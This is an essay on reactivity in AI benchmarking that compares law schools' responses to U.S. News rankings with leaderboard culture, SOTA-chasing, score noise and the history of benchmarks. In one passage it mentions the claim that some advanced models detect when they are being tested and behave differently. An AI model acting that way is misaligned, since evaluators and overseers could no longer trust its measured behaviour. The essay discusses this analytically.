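# Reactivity in AI Benchmarking and State-of-the-Art Culture

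## What reactivity means and how it could apply to AI benchmarks

Reactivity is the tendency of people to change their behaviour because someone is evaluating, observing or measuring them. Psychologists have long treated it as a nuisance, because people who know an experimenter is watching may not behave as they ordinarily would. Sociologists have studied how staff at schools and universities respond when newspapers, funders and governments publish measures of those institutions. The staff's responses are sometimes strong enough to change the institution.

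A widely cited study of reactivity, Espeland and Sauder's *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), examined how American law schools responded when the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* began to rank them. AI researchers and companies also compete on public measures, called benchmarks. It is an open question whether the processes that changed the law schools are also at work in AI.

### Benchmarks, leaderboards and the state of the art

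A benchmark is a fixed task, with data and a scoring rule, on which people compare AI systems. One of the earliest and simplest dates from around 1960, when several American laboratories were working on programs to read handwriting. Each laboratory judged its own method, so nobody could tell which was best. In *AI as a Sport*, a history of competitive benchmarking, Orr and Kang (2024) describe how two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the 26 letters and ten digits. The resulting 1,800 characters went onto punch cards, and Highleyman later offered a copy to anyone who would pay for reproduction and shipping. The scoring rule was the share of characters that a program read correctly. Two other researchers, Bledsoe and Browning, had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method, but it scored only 19.6% on the shared cards.

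A program that learns from examples can score well on them by memorising them. Bledsoe therefore let his program learn from 40 of the writers and scored it on the other ten. Those ten writers' 360 characters are a test set, the part of a benchmark's data that researchers keep out of training and use only for scoring. This is now standard practice. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes the convention as letting researchers do anything they like with the training data, then ranking the models on the test data.

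Suppose that five laboratories run their programs on the same 360 handwritten characters and somebody posts the results in a ranked list, called a leaderboard. If the best program reads 91% of the characters, 91% is the state of the art, or SOTA, until another program does better. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, finds the phrase in eighteenth-century writing on navigation, where it meant the present condition of a technical subject. In machine learning it now means only the top position on a ranked list. A claim to the state of the art therefore covers only these characters under this scoring rule. Whether it is also evidence of how well the program reads handwriting in general depends on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure.

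Nobody planned for Highleyman's cards to become a benchmark, and he called them an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard". According to Orr and Kang, later benchmarks often arose just as casually, when a team tested a successful system on whatever data it had and later teams had to use the same data to claim an improvement.

### The law school study

Espeland and Sauder drew on supporting data and 136 interviews about the *U.S. News* ranking, which gives each law school a single score out of 100. *A theoretical framework for explaining the paradox of university rankings* (Kaidesoja, 2022) reports that in 2014 reputation accounted for 40% of that score, selectivity in admissions for 25%, graduates' success in finding work for 20% and faculty resources for 15%. The formula did not include teaching quality.

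Espeland chose law schools partly because the ranking was still fairly new, so long-serving staff could describe their work before and after it, as she recalled in a later interview (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification*, 2021). Such interviews can show how people understood the ranking, what they did about it and why. They can also reveal practices that no official statistic records. They are much weaker evidence of how much the ranking changed. *U.S. News* covered the whole field, so there were no unranked law schools for comparison, and a dean who blames the ranking for a decision may have had other reasons too. Access was also a problem, and Espeland remembered people who admired the project but would not let the researchers study their own school.

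The study explains its findings through two mechanisms. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people's reactions to a measure make its predictions or assumptions come true. The idea goes back to the sociologist Robert Merton, and Espeland and Sauder found four ways this happened.

- **Outside audiences.** Two schools may differ by a sliver, too little to say anything about their quality, yet one stands above the other in the magazine and applicants choose accordingly. The higher school then enrols students with better scores on the Law School Admission Test. Those scores feed into the next ranking, and a gap that meant nothing at the start becomes real.
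- **Earlier ranks in later surveys.** The reputation part of the score comes from surveys of academics and practitioners. The United States has over 200 law schools, far more than any respondent can know in detail. Respondents who know little about a school fall back on its last published rank, and their answers then seem to confirm it.
- **Budgets.** University administrators who fund a law school according to its rank, or who pay for whatever might raise it, alter the school's resources. Spending per student is itself one of the inputs.
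- **Resemblance.** *U.S. News* applied one formula to schools with quite different missions, some of them oriented towards public service. A school that reorganises itself around the formula becomes the kind of school the formula describes.

The other mechanism is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into quantities on one shared scale. It reduces everything particular about a school to one number that a reader can use without knowing anything about legal education. It also places schools that once had little to do with one another in a single ranking, each at an exact distance from the rest. In the interview with Ossandón, Espeland described how this affected deans. Places in a ranking are zero-sum, so a school could do everything well and still drop because a rival had done something else, perhaps something the dean thought improper.

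The third feature of commensuration is that it prompts doubt. When something as vague as the quality of a school is given a precise number, people begin to ask what the number stands for. The deans could explain at length what the ranking left out, but they could not escape it, because applicants, employers and donors kept consulting it. Kaidesoja reports that when some schools refused to supply data, *U.S. News* filled the gaps with its own unflattering estimates, and almost all of them gave in.

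Espeland and Sauder sorted the consequences into three effects. First, schools moved resources, putting money into merit scholarships, which attract applicants with high test scores and so raise the school's median. Second, schools redefined work. Careers offices exist to help students find jobs, but because employment figures counted towards the rank, staff spent more time tracking down graduates and recording what they were doing. Sauder later recalled administrators who knew of colleagues dismissed because their numbers were too low. Third, schools engaged in gaming, which means raising a number without improving the quality it is supposed to measure. For example, the medians left out part-time students, so a school could admit applicants with weak scores as part-timers without lowering its published median.

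Merit scholarships fall between the first effect and the third. A school that uses them to attract stronger applicants does have stronger students, so the figure is accurate. The gain for legal education as a whole is doubtful, since most of those applicants would have gone to another law school. Much of the argument over AI benchmarks concerns similar in-between cases, which the word "gaming" does not describe well.

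### Goodhart's law is a narrower claim

Many people would call all of this Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) uses this remark as an epigraph. The popular version, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

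Goodhart's law is about what happens to a measure. Median test scores, for example, are a fair sign of how well prepared a school's students are, but they become a worse sign once deans start managing the median. The law does not cover who reacted, how they did so, or what became of the scholarship fund or the careers office. Reactivity concerns the people and the institution, and the measure is only one of the things that may change.

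Reactivity can make a measure more accurate, which Strathern's version of Goodhart's law gives no reason to expect. If law schools grow to resemble the ranking formula, or if good applicants sort themselves by rank, the ranking may describe the schools more accurately than it did at first. Reactivity can also change a field without affecting the measure's accuracy, which matters as much for AI. Suppose a benchmark remains a sound test of reading handwriting, but every laboratory drops its work on speech because of it. Goodhart's law doesn't cover this large reactive effect, since the measure is as good as ever. Evidence about whether a benchmark's scores are still trustworthy therefore cannot settle whether the benchmark has changed the direction of research.

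### Weak points in the framework

Later research on rankings has extended the framework more often than challenged it, but the extensions reveal some gaps. Kaidesoja adds the Matthew effect, Merton's term for recognition going to those who already have it. The sociologist Richard Münch had applied the idea to universities. In his account, a high rank attracts students, researchers and money, which help secure the next high rank, and the distance between top and bottom widens. The ways a ranking becomes self-fulfilling contribute to this process, but they explain how a single school's rank comes true. Inequality across a field is a separate outcome that needs its own evidence.

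The mechanisms begin to work once outsiders such as applicants and employers take a ranking seriously, but they do not explain why people do so. Kaidesoja suggests that people read a university ranking as they read a league table in sport, where a team's position does follow from an agreed and objective count. He presents this as a plausible mechanism and does not test it on readers of rankings. Still, it is suggestive that Orr and Kang made the same comparison when they described AI benchmarking.

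Espeland told Ossandón that the model she and Sauder developed "underplays" how far numbers help to produce the thing they measure. This is a serious omission in AI. Orr and Kang argue that researchers can hardly conceive of a recognised machine learning task apart from its benchmark. If they are right, there may be no independent quality to check the score against. Sauder said he thinks of the framework only as a set of concepts, not as a model, and he is probably correct. This means that the framework does not predict which mechanism will dominate or how strong it will be, and that a ranking can count as an example of reactivity whether it grows more or less accurate. Anyone who applies the concepts to a new field therefore has to say beforehand what evidence would count against them.

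### What the same processes would look like in AI

The table below does this for AI. Its entries are expectations to be tested, and none of them is yet a finding.

| Law school study | What would count as the same thing in AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-fulfilling prophecy | A small lead in score brings a laboratory users, recruits or funds, and these produce its next high score; or builders design systems to fit the benchmark | Leads in score make no difference to users, hiring, funding or design |
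| Commensuration | People compare unlike systems by one number, treat their makers as rivals on that scale, and argue over what the number means | People compare systems ability by ability and ignore the combined number |
| Moved resources | Laboratories shift money, staff or computing time towards what prominent benchmarks score | Spending follows the same course whether or not a benchmark exists |
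| Redefined work | Running and reporting benchmarks becomes a routine duty, and a new best score comes to count as a research contribution | Duties and standards for publication stay as they were before the benchmark |
| Gaming | A score rises and the ability behind it does not, for example because builders trained the system on test questions | Fresh questions of the same kind give the same scores |

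Some parts of reactivity apply to AI benchmarks more easily than others. Commensuration has an almost exact counterpart in GLUE, a benchmark that combines nine language tasks into a single score. The score is an unweighted average, which Campolo calls somewhat arbitrary, much as the weights in the *U.S. News* formula are. The self-fulfilling prophecy that works through surveys applies poorly. Reputation makes up two fifths of a law school's score, so last year's rank can affect this year's by influencing the people surveyed, but the score on a fixed test set depends only on the answers. Something similar may happen when researchers choose a benchmark. They trust a dataset because others have used it, and by using it they give the next team the same reason to trust it.

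Scores also differ from ranks, because every program in the handwriting example could improve in the same year but only one could hold first place. The anxiety that Espeland described is therefore likely to be more about the state of the art and leaderboard positions than about scores themselves.

The cases differ in two larger ways. An outsider ranks law schools even if they decline to cooperate, whereas AI companies often choose which scores to publish, as *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) documents. Espeland and Sauder wrote that reactivity may depend on whether others impose a measure or people adopt it voluntarily. A company that can leave out a bad result has less reason to reorganise its work to improve it. But voluntary measures may have more influence on people who enjoy them. Campolo retells the linguist Mark Liberman's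 recollection of researchers who objected when their funders first required scoring, but were soon scoring their own systems as often as they could. Liberman compared the cycle of training and testing to gambling and called it addictive, while no dean in the law school study seems to have felt that way about the *U.S. News* rankings.

Espeland and Sauder also raised the number of rival measures as a condition. Law schools faced one dominant ranking. Where several compete, Kaidesoja expects each to have less influence, and he cites the global university rankings as an example. On this reasoning, the large number of AI benchmarks should weaken the influence of any one of them. It also gives researchers more freedom to choose among them, because, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out, they can report the benchmarks on which their models happen to do best.

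The other large difference is what gets scored. A law school ranking judges the same people who react to it, whereas a benchmark scores a model and the model's builders react. They can run the test privately, adjust the model and run it again before anyone else sees a score. *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, disputes this division of roles. It argues that benchmarks feed directly into what a model learns to optimise, so the model adapts with no human in between, and that some advanced models can detect when they are being tested. The first point seems overstated, since somebody has to decide to train a model towards a benchmark, and that decision is a builder's reaction. The second has no parallel among the law schools. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test looks rather like the psychologist's self-conscious subject. But reactivity in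 Espeland and Sauder's sense concerns people, and a finding about a model's behaviour under test would not by itself show that anyone in the field had changed what they do.

Most studies of AI benchmarks do not use Espeland and Sauder's terms, so any match between the studies' findings and the table is an interpretation. Campolo comes closest, citing earlier work on commensuration by Espeland and Mitchell Stevens and arguing that an orderly succession of best scores keeps models comparable over time. Orr and Kang write about standards and competition without citing the law school study. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, take their framework from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young and ask whom benchmarking harms, which is more a moral question than a causal one.

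For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, five of them doctoral students, about leaderboards for language models. They describe people who distrust the rankings but still use them as a rough guide, much as the deans did. Yet five of the eight had known little or nothing about such leaderboards beforehand, and seven relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations when choosing a model. Researchers in natural language processing felt pressure to compare their work with the state of the art, while those in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported none. The sample is too small to show how common these attitudes are, and it was recruited through one university department and acquaintances. But the interviews give some reason to expect that reactivity in AI, where it exists, will be uneven and strongest among researchers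 whose publications depend on the scores.

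## Arguments that benchmarks distort AI research, and the replies

In 1995 the computer scientist Lorenza Saitta complained that benchmarks let researchers publish dull papers about small variations on existing methods, each with a small gain in score. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) quotes her in support of a broader attack on benchmarking. Critics since Saitta have tended to mix two claims, that benchmarks do not measure the abilities people think they measure and that the pursuit of record scores has changed what researchers do. The first claim does not depend on reactivity, because a test can be a poor measure before anyone has had time to react to it.

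### Can a finite test stand for a general ability?

The title of the 2021 paper comes from a Sesame Street book in which the puppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum's rooms are arbitrary, including one for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark has the same fault when people present it as a measure of general ability. Any dataset, however large, is finite, and its makers assembled it at a particular time and place from the material available.

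One of their two cases is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that one of its creators called an attempt to map "the entire world of objects". Its categories come from 12 branches of WordNet, an English word database that other researchers had built for another purpose. About 45% of the pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. The objects also tend to be in the middle of the frame, which is seldom where people see them in real life.

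The other case is GLUE, a language benchmark of nine tasks. Its creators asked colleagues informally for ideas, received 30 proposals and narrowed them down partly by licence, file format and how much room each left for improvement. Every task they chose involves a single sentence or a pair of sentences, and the set does not systematically cover skills such as handling negation. Raji and colleagues deny that doing well on all nine tasks amounts to understanding language.

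Their argument is weaker than the museum comparison suggests, because a test can provide evidence about a subject without covering all of it. An examiner who draws questions at random from a syllabus can estimate how much of the syllabus a student knows. A more damaging objection to ImageNet and GLUE is that nobody defined the full subject they were supposed to sample. If "language understanding" has no agreed contents, GLUE's nine tasks can't be a sample of it.

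Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks for concrete tasks with a known use, such as transcribing speech, and study broader abilities by other means. Researchers could write test items one by one to cover known difficulties, break results down by group, or analyse the errors a system makes. They could also remove one component at a time to see what it contributes, or measure how much energy and memory a model needs.

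*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the best check on whether the criticism still applies. The team searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and had 29 experts examine the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. About 78% of these papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and merely suggesting that the design better captured what users wanted was enough to count. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part.

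The criticism has largely held up, though the review has limits. It recorded what papers reported, and a benchmark may be valid even if its makers never showed it. It left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. When two experts examined the same paper, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The review is more favourable to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Bean and colleagues judge it a generally valid test of grade-school maths, even though contamination has probably raised scores over time, but they doubt its validity as a test of logical reasoning. Raji and colleagues drew the same distinction between a specific task and a general ability. This suggests that the validity problem lies more in the claims people make from scores than in the tests themselves.

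### Record scores and peer review

Critics of SOTA-chasing, meaning research aimed mainly at beating the best reported score, try to explain how a weak benchmark comes to change research, which it does not do by itself. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, blame poor leadership and "iffy reviewing processes". Reviewing could have this effect because a busy reviewer can check in a minute whether a method beats the record, while judging whether the underlying idea is good takes longer and invites argument. Authors who expect to be judged this way will choose projects that can beat the record.

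Church and Kordoni think chasing state-of-the-art results displaces interdisciplinary work and cooperation between rivals. They also warned that claims of superhuman performance could raise expectations too far and bring on another "AI winter", a period in which funding falls sharply, though none has followed.

A single accuracy figure also leaves out other qualities that users value, such as efficiency. Suppose one program reads 91% of handwritten characters and another reads 90.5% with a fiftieth of the computing power. The first holds the record, but a post office would probably buy the second. In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) argue that leaderboards have helped to produce more accurate models at the expense of fairness, efficiency and robustness. They want leaderboards to require figures on these qualities so that users can re-rank the models to suit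 their own needs. Their argument gives a good reason to think that leaderboards create an incentive to neglect these qualities, but it is harder to say how much fairness or efficiency the field lost, because nobody knows what researchers would have worked on otherwise.

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) renews the complaint in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*. He describes a "complexity premium", in which reviewers treat large models and elaborate training as signs of depth. He also points out that a higher score can fail to show which changes helped. If a team changes four things at once and the score rises by a point, two of the changes may have helped while the other two hurt.

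He proposes starting from an idea, working out what observable effect it should have in a real model, and designing an experiment to look for that effect. One of his examples is mixup, which trains a model on blends of two inputs, with their labels blended in the same proportion. Mixup is based on the idea that the model should behave smoothly between examples. A researcher can test this by feeding the model a series of blends and checking whether its output shifts roughly in proportion. This test doesn't require a record score or a large laboratory.

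Diaz-Rodriguez accepts that benchmark-driven work has brought progress. Like the earlier critics, he relies on argument rather than a count of rejected papers, although researchers interviewed about their careers describe similar pressure.

### What a one-point lead is worth

Commensuration can place models on a scale more precisely than the evidence supports. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a popular set of graduate-level science questions. Those questions are a sample of the similar questions that somebody might have written, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of such differences. For a share *p* of *n* questions answered correctly, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here comes to √(0.8 × 0.2/198), or about 2.8 percentage points.

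Now suppose a rival model scores 81%. A leaderboard ranks it first, although its one-point lead amounts to two questions on this test. If the two models had been tested on separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 4 points, four times the lead.

In practice both models answer the same questions, and comparing them question by question can be much more precise. Questions that both got right or both got wrong don't help distinguish them, so only the disagreements count. If the models had taken separate tests, a lead of 12 questions, or about six points, would be about 1.6 standard errors, short of the two that researchers usually ask for. But if they answered the same questions, disagreed on only 20, and the leader got 16 of those right, the standard error drops to about 2.2 points and the lead is convincing.

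Even with this method, the one-point lead is far from statistically significant. In the best case for the rival, the two models' results differed on only two questions, and the rival got both right. If each model were equally likely to win each of those questions, one model or the other would win both half the time.

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. Readers of most benchmarks therefore could not tell whether a lead was real or due to chance. This matters most for small leads, because re-tests on fresh questions have mostly preserved the broad order of models. Much as with the law schools, a difference too small to mean anything becomes a difference in rank that a company can announce.

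Averaging scores across tasks also creates a problem, because it counts a point on one task as equal to a point on another even when the tasks require different levels of accuracy. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy might be enough for a botanist classifying irises, while anyone separating edible mushrooms from poisonous ones would want 99% or more.

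### Discipline, and who can afford to compete

Campolo's explanation of why machine learning accepted this kind of scoring so readily begins with the field's weak standing. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, published a letter dismissing speech recognition as the work of "mad inventors" and "untrustworthy engineers" and discouraging further funding. Benchmarks later gave the field something to show its funders. Campolo compares this to the US Army Corps of Engineers, whose engineers took up cost-benefit analysis when politicians challenged their judgement.

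He offers two hypotheses about what happened next. The first, which he calls normalizing research, is that a shared score lets people with incompatible theories compete without settling their differences. This avoids conflict and motivates researchers, but leaves the deeper disputes unexamined. If papers on basic questions became rarer wherever one benchmark dominated, that would support his hypothesis, but he does not test this.

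Campolo's second hypothesis is that benchmarks encourage extrapolation. When scores approach the ceiling, somebody builds a harder benchmark and researchers start setting records again. People come to expect more of the same improvement, which Campolo considers a surprisingly conservative outlook for a field that talks so much about transformation. The expectation is defensible as long as scores keep rising.

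Branford and Kraft argue that leaderboard positions often reflect access to computing power, private data and engineers as much as ingenuity. If recognition depends on setting benchmark records, smaller laboratories must either chase records they cannot reach or do work that few people notice.

Branford and Kraft think marginalised users lose as well, for a different reason. Training data is expensive to collect and label. If a benchmark's questions are mostly about Western subjects, data about other regions won't raise a company's score, so the company has a reason not to pay for it. People who ask about those regions then get worse answers, even from a model with an excellent score. On this account, most of those involved do nothing wrong individually, but the injustice is avoidable because the largest companies could change the arrangement and have not.

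One objection is that advanced research is simply expensive. Branford and Kraft call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because benchmarks have fixed a narrow idea of what counts as an advance and that makes the research expensive, much as law schools grew to fit the formula that ranked them. Their reply is only partly convincing. Larger models have also improved at many things that early benchmarks never measured, so some of the expense comes from using methods that work. The claim about training data is plausible, but Branford and Kraft present no new data, and checking it would take evidence of how companies spend their data budgets.

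### Shared tests as coordination

Defenders of benchmarks can point to how hard it was to judge methods without them. One handwriting program did far worse on Highleyman's shared punch cards than on its makers' own data. Before the US government's FERET programme began in 1993, few developers of face recognition had tested their methods on a common set of pictures, so nobody could make an informed comparison. Shared tests also sped up research. Raji and colleagues recount that in speech recognition and machine translation, they allowed researchers who had been updating their results about twice a year to test an idea every hour. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the problems with benchmarks, notes that AI companies value them as a cheap and frequent signal of how a model is developing.

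The statistician David Donoho, whom Campolo quotes, goes further, writing that machine learning has succeeded in essentially those fields that systematically adopted public data, a held-back test set and an automatic score. But these practices may not have caused the success, since problems with clear right answers are easy to score and may also be the easiest for a machine to learn.

Anyone who makes the coordination reply concedes that benchmarks are reactive, since a test can only coordinate a field if researchers change their work because of it. The two sides disagree about whether the change was worth it. The history that Raji and colleagues give can support either view. In the 1960s chess drew AI researchers towards methods that search many moves ahead, and they neglected other problems. ImageNet later made the rise of deep learning possible, and the language model BERT first showed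 strong results on GLUE. To call any of these a distortion, a critic needs some idea of what researchers would have achieved otherwise.

### One ability or many

A further reply addresses the claim that benchmarks cannot measure general ability. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as one would expect if the scores reflected a common ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) build on this pattern by estimating one ability figure for each model and one difficulty figure for each benchmark, so that a model should score well where its ability exceeds the difficulty. Because some models have taken more than one benchmark, the method can compare two models that never took the same one.

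Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, try to separate broad ability from the quirks of particular tests and from effects such as model size. Their results give some support to both sides. They find that scores on knowledge-heavy tests keep rising strongly with size, but that gains on reasoning-focused tests are much smaller once they allow for general ability. They also warn that leaderboard scores contain a lot of noise and that people read too much into tiny gaps.

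Scores could also rise together because companies know which benchmarks are prominent and may prepare their models for all of them at once. Reactivity would then produce the pattern itself. Comparing benchmarks with one another cannot rule this out, so models would have to be tested on tasks that nobody has turned into a standard test.

Epoch AI, a research group that publishes a combined benchmark index, tested AI models on its own office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports the results for jobs such as graphic design and planning research projects, which the researchers graded by the standard they expect of colleagues. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 65% on average. This matched the index fairly well, where the two models scored 164 and 166.

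*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the successors to those two. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for its employees. A model can therefore lead on benchmarks and still fall short of what a job requires.

One group's office work is a narrow basis for judging models, and the choice of tasks affects which model ranks first. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from eleven areas, including chip design, law and finance, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first despite its weakness in software engineering. The index also hides such differences. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software. A common ability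 probably separates strong models from weak ones, but the choice of tasks can matter more when comparing two models near the top.

Some gaps between benchmarks and real work have causes other than reactivity. Hong and colleagues give three reasons for the gaps: benchmark designers often aim to measure progress over earlier models rather than compare models with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models to the test. Only training to the test is clearly a case of people reacting to a measure.

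### Famous problems as benchmarks

In mathematics, an unsolved problem can serve as a benchmark. In September 2026, AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize (Gans, 2026, *The Mathematicians are struggling*). On 11 September, Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that AI companies harm mathematics by using such problems as a benchmark.

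The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems. They object that a solution is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. It used to be a reliable proxy because solving a famous problem took new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. A company that wants the solution for its own sake can announce it and move on, without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. The medallists fear that a large number of such results could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas and interrupt the way mathematicians pass on what they know.

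In this unusual case, the pressure to do well on a measure has not made the result invalid. A company that trains a model on test questions gets a false score, but a correct proof is correct no matter who produced it or why. Other mathematicians can use the theorem immediately and can still look for a proof that explains more.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes a similar case in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He writes that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood and on arguments too long for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups. He sees formally verified machine proofs as an addition to mathematicians' existing tools. Nguyen works for one of the companies the medallists are criticising, but he describes these practices accurately.

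The harm to mathematics is so far only a prediction. The declaration came out of about a week of discussion among its signatories, and it includes no figures on students, publications or neglected areas. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher who wrote the other response, agrees that understanding is the goal but thinks the medallists are too easy on their own profession. Universities have long judged mathematicians by their publication lists and by counts of papers and citations. On his account, mathematicians were rewarding output over understanding well before AI companies took an interest in their problems.

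## Histories and counts of how benchmarks are used

Critics of benchmarks rely mostly on argument, but researchers can test some of their claims using historical records and counts of published work. Interviews and old documents show how researchers worked before benchmarks and how their work changed afterwards. Counts show which benchmarks people use, but not why they use them.

Koch and Peterson (2024) combine history and counts in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, read archives going back to the 1950s, and analysed about 90,000 papers.

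### How funders introduced benchmarking

For decades DARPA, the US military's research agency and the main American funder of AI, had little means of judging the work it paid for. It gave large grants to a few leading researchers and let them set their own aims. Many of its programme managers lacked the expertise to assess the research, and grantees avoided embarrassing one another in front of them. According to an official history that Koch and Peterson quote, managers relied partly on a speaker's "body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

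AI funding collapsed in the late 1980s, after companies had promised too much for "expert systems", programs that applied hand-written if-then rules. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, had proposed a way to see immediately what a grant had bought. Teams would compete to transcribe recordings they had not heard before. The most accurate team would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

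Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first competition in 1987, with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recorded speech which words are most likely. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but to everyone's surprise BBN's was slightly more accurate. Five more teams joined the following year, and BBN's model won clearly.

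Orr and Kang add that a separate agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, prepared the test data and did the scoring, so DARPA no longer had to rely on the engineers' own reports of their progress. Although benchmarking began as a condition of funding, some laboratories joined the evaluations without DARPA money, so they evidently saw some other benefit.

Companies later ran competitions of their own. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. About 40,000 teams entered, and many followed their positions on a public leaderboard. The winning entry of 2009 combined 104 algorithms. Netflix never used it because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. By then Netflix had also started streaming films, and what customers watched had become more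 useful to it than their ratings. The contest moved a great deal of effort towards one company's problem, but people entered for the prize money and the unusually large dataset as well as the leaderboard.

### Scores take over from slower judgement

Koch and Peterson distinguish two ways a field can judge its work. In "organic" evaluation, reviewers and readers weigh a result by many standards, such as how much it explains, how simple it is and how few resources it takes to use, and they can take years to agree. "Formal" evaluation applies one or a few standards set in advance and gives an immediate result. Benchmarking is a type of formal evaluation, and the standard it used was accuracy.

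Pat Langley, the first editor of machine learning's first journal, asked for papers that assessed methods through theory and psychology as well as experiments. Many papers included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples. Later papers mostly replaced the curve with a table of final scores, which didn't show how much data a method needed.

This is good evidence of redefined work, because researchers changed what they reported and what they expected of one another. Koch and Peterson go further, writing that a record score replaced theoretical novelty as a necessary but not sufficient condition for publishing at the main conferences. Their interviews make this believable, but they did not compare accepted papers with rejected ones.

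The spread of deep learning weakened the older standards further. Deep learning trains large networks made of many layers of simple units, and even the people who build them struggle to explain how they reach their answers. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, accepting an award at NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, compared deep learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, did not dispute that theory was lacking, but he replied that ignoring the methods that worked best because researchers could not yet explain them was like looking for lost keys under a street light when they had been lost elsewhere.

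A later preprint, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, emphasises this connection more. It appears to be a revision of Koch and Peterson's 2024 paper, since it covers the same years with the same kinds of evidence. Koch's University of Chicago research page, *Cultural Evolution and Deep Learning*, describes the same project and lists Peterson among his collaborators. The 2024 version argues that benchmarking created the conditions for deep learning, and it discusses the networks' opacity mainly as a reason other sciences will come to depend on benchmarks. The later version describes a "symbiosis" within AI itself. Benchmarks favoured accuracy, at which large networks excelled, and because nobody could easily explain the networks, researchers had little except benchmarks to judge them by.

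### Did benchmarks make deep learning win?

Koch and Peterson searched papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for keywords linked to five AI approaches. Publications on deep learning rose sharply from 2013, while those on other methods, such as support vector machines, a statistical technique popular in the 1990s, stayed roughly level.

Koch and Peterson count this as a decline because the field was growing so fast. If a method accounts for 300 of 3,000 papers in one year and 300 of 9,000 a few years later, its share falls from 10% to 3.3%. But just as many people may be working on it as before, with newcomers choosing deep learning instead. The figures show that other approaches made up a smaller share of the field, but not that researchers abandoned them, so they only partly support Koch and Peterson's statement that deep learning developed at the expense of other research.

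This is a self-fulfilling prophecy only if people's confidence in deep learning helped to make it superior. Koch and Peterson describe how that could have happened. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the competition based on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs. Facebook hired LeCun to start an AI laboratory the next year, and large companies bought the data and computing power that produced further records. Researchers who needed a record score to get published did best by slightly changing the model that held the current record. Fewer people improved the alternatives, which then fell further behind.

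The rival explanation is that deep learning simply worked better, and much of Koch and Peterson's own evidence supports it. AlexNet's error rate was more than ten percentage points below that of any competitor, a large gap compared with the small differences that separate law schools. Its design was nearly identical to a network LeCun had built in 1989, but graphics chips and ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures allowed it to have 60 million adjustable parameters. Other methods could not benefit as much from the chips and data. Google founded its Google Brain laboratory in 2011, before AlexNet won, so that investment cannot have been a reaction to the win.

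Better performance can explain why deep learning overtook its competitors, but not why researchers settled on accuracy as the standard or why they did so little afterwards to improve methods that need less data or are easier to interpret. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls ImageNet inseparable from the deep learning revolution. That could be true whether ImageNet revealed that deep learning was better, drew researchers towards it, or did both.

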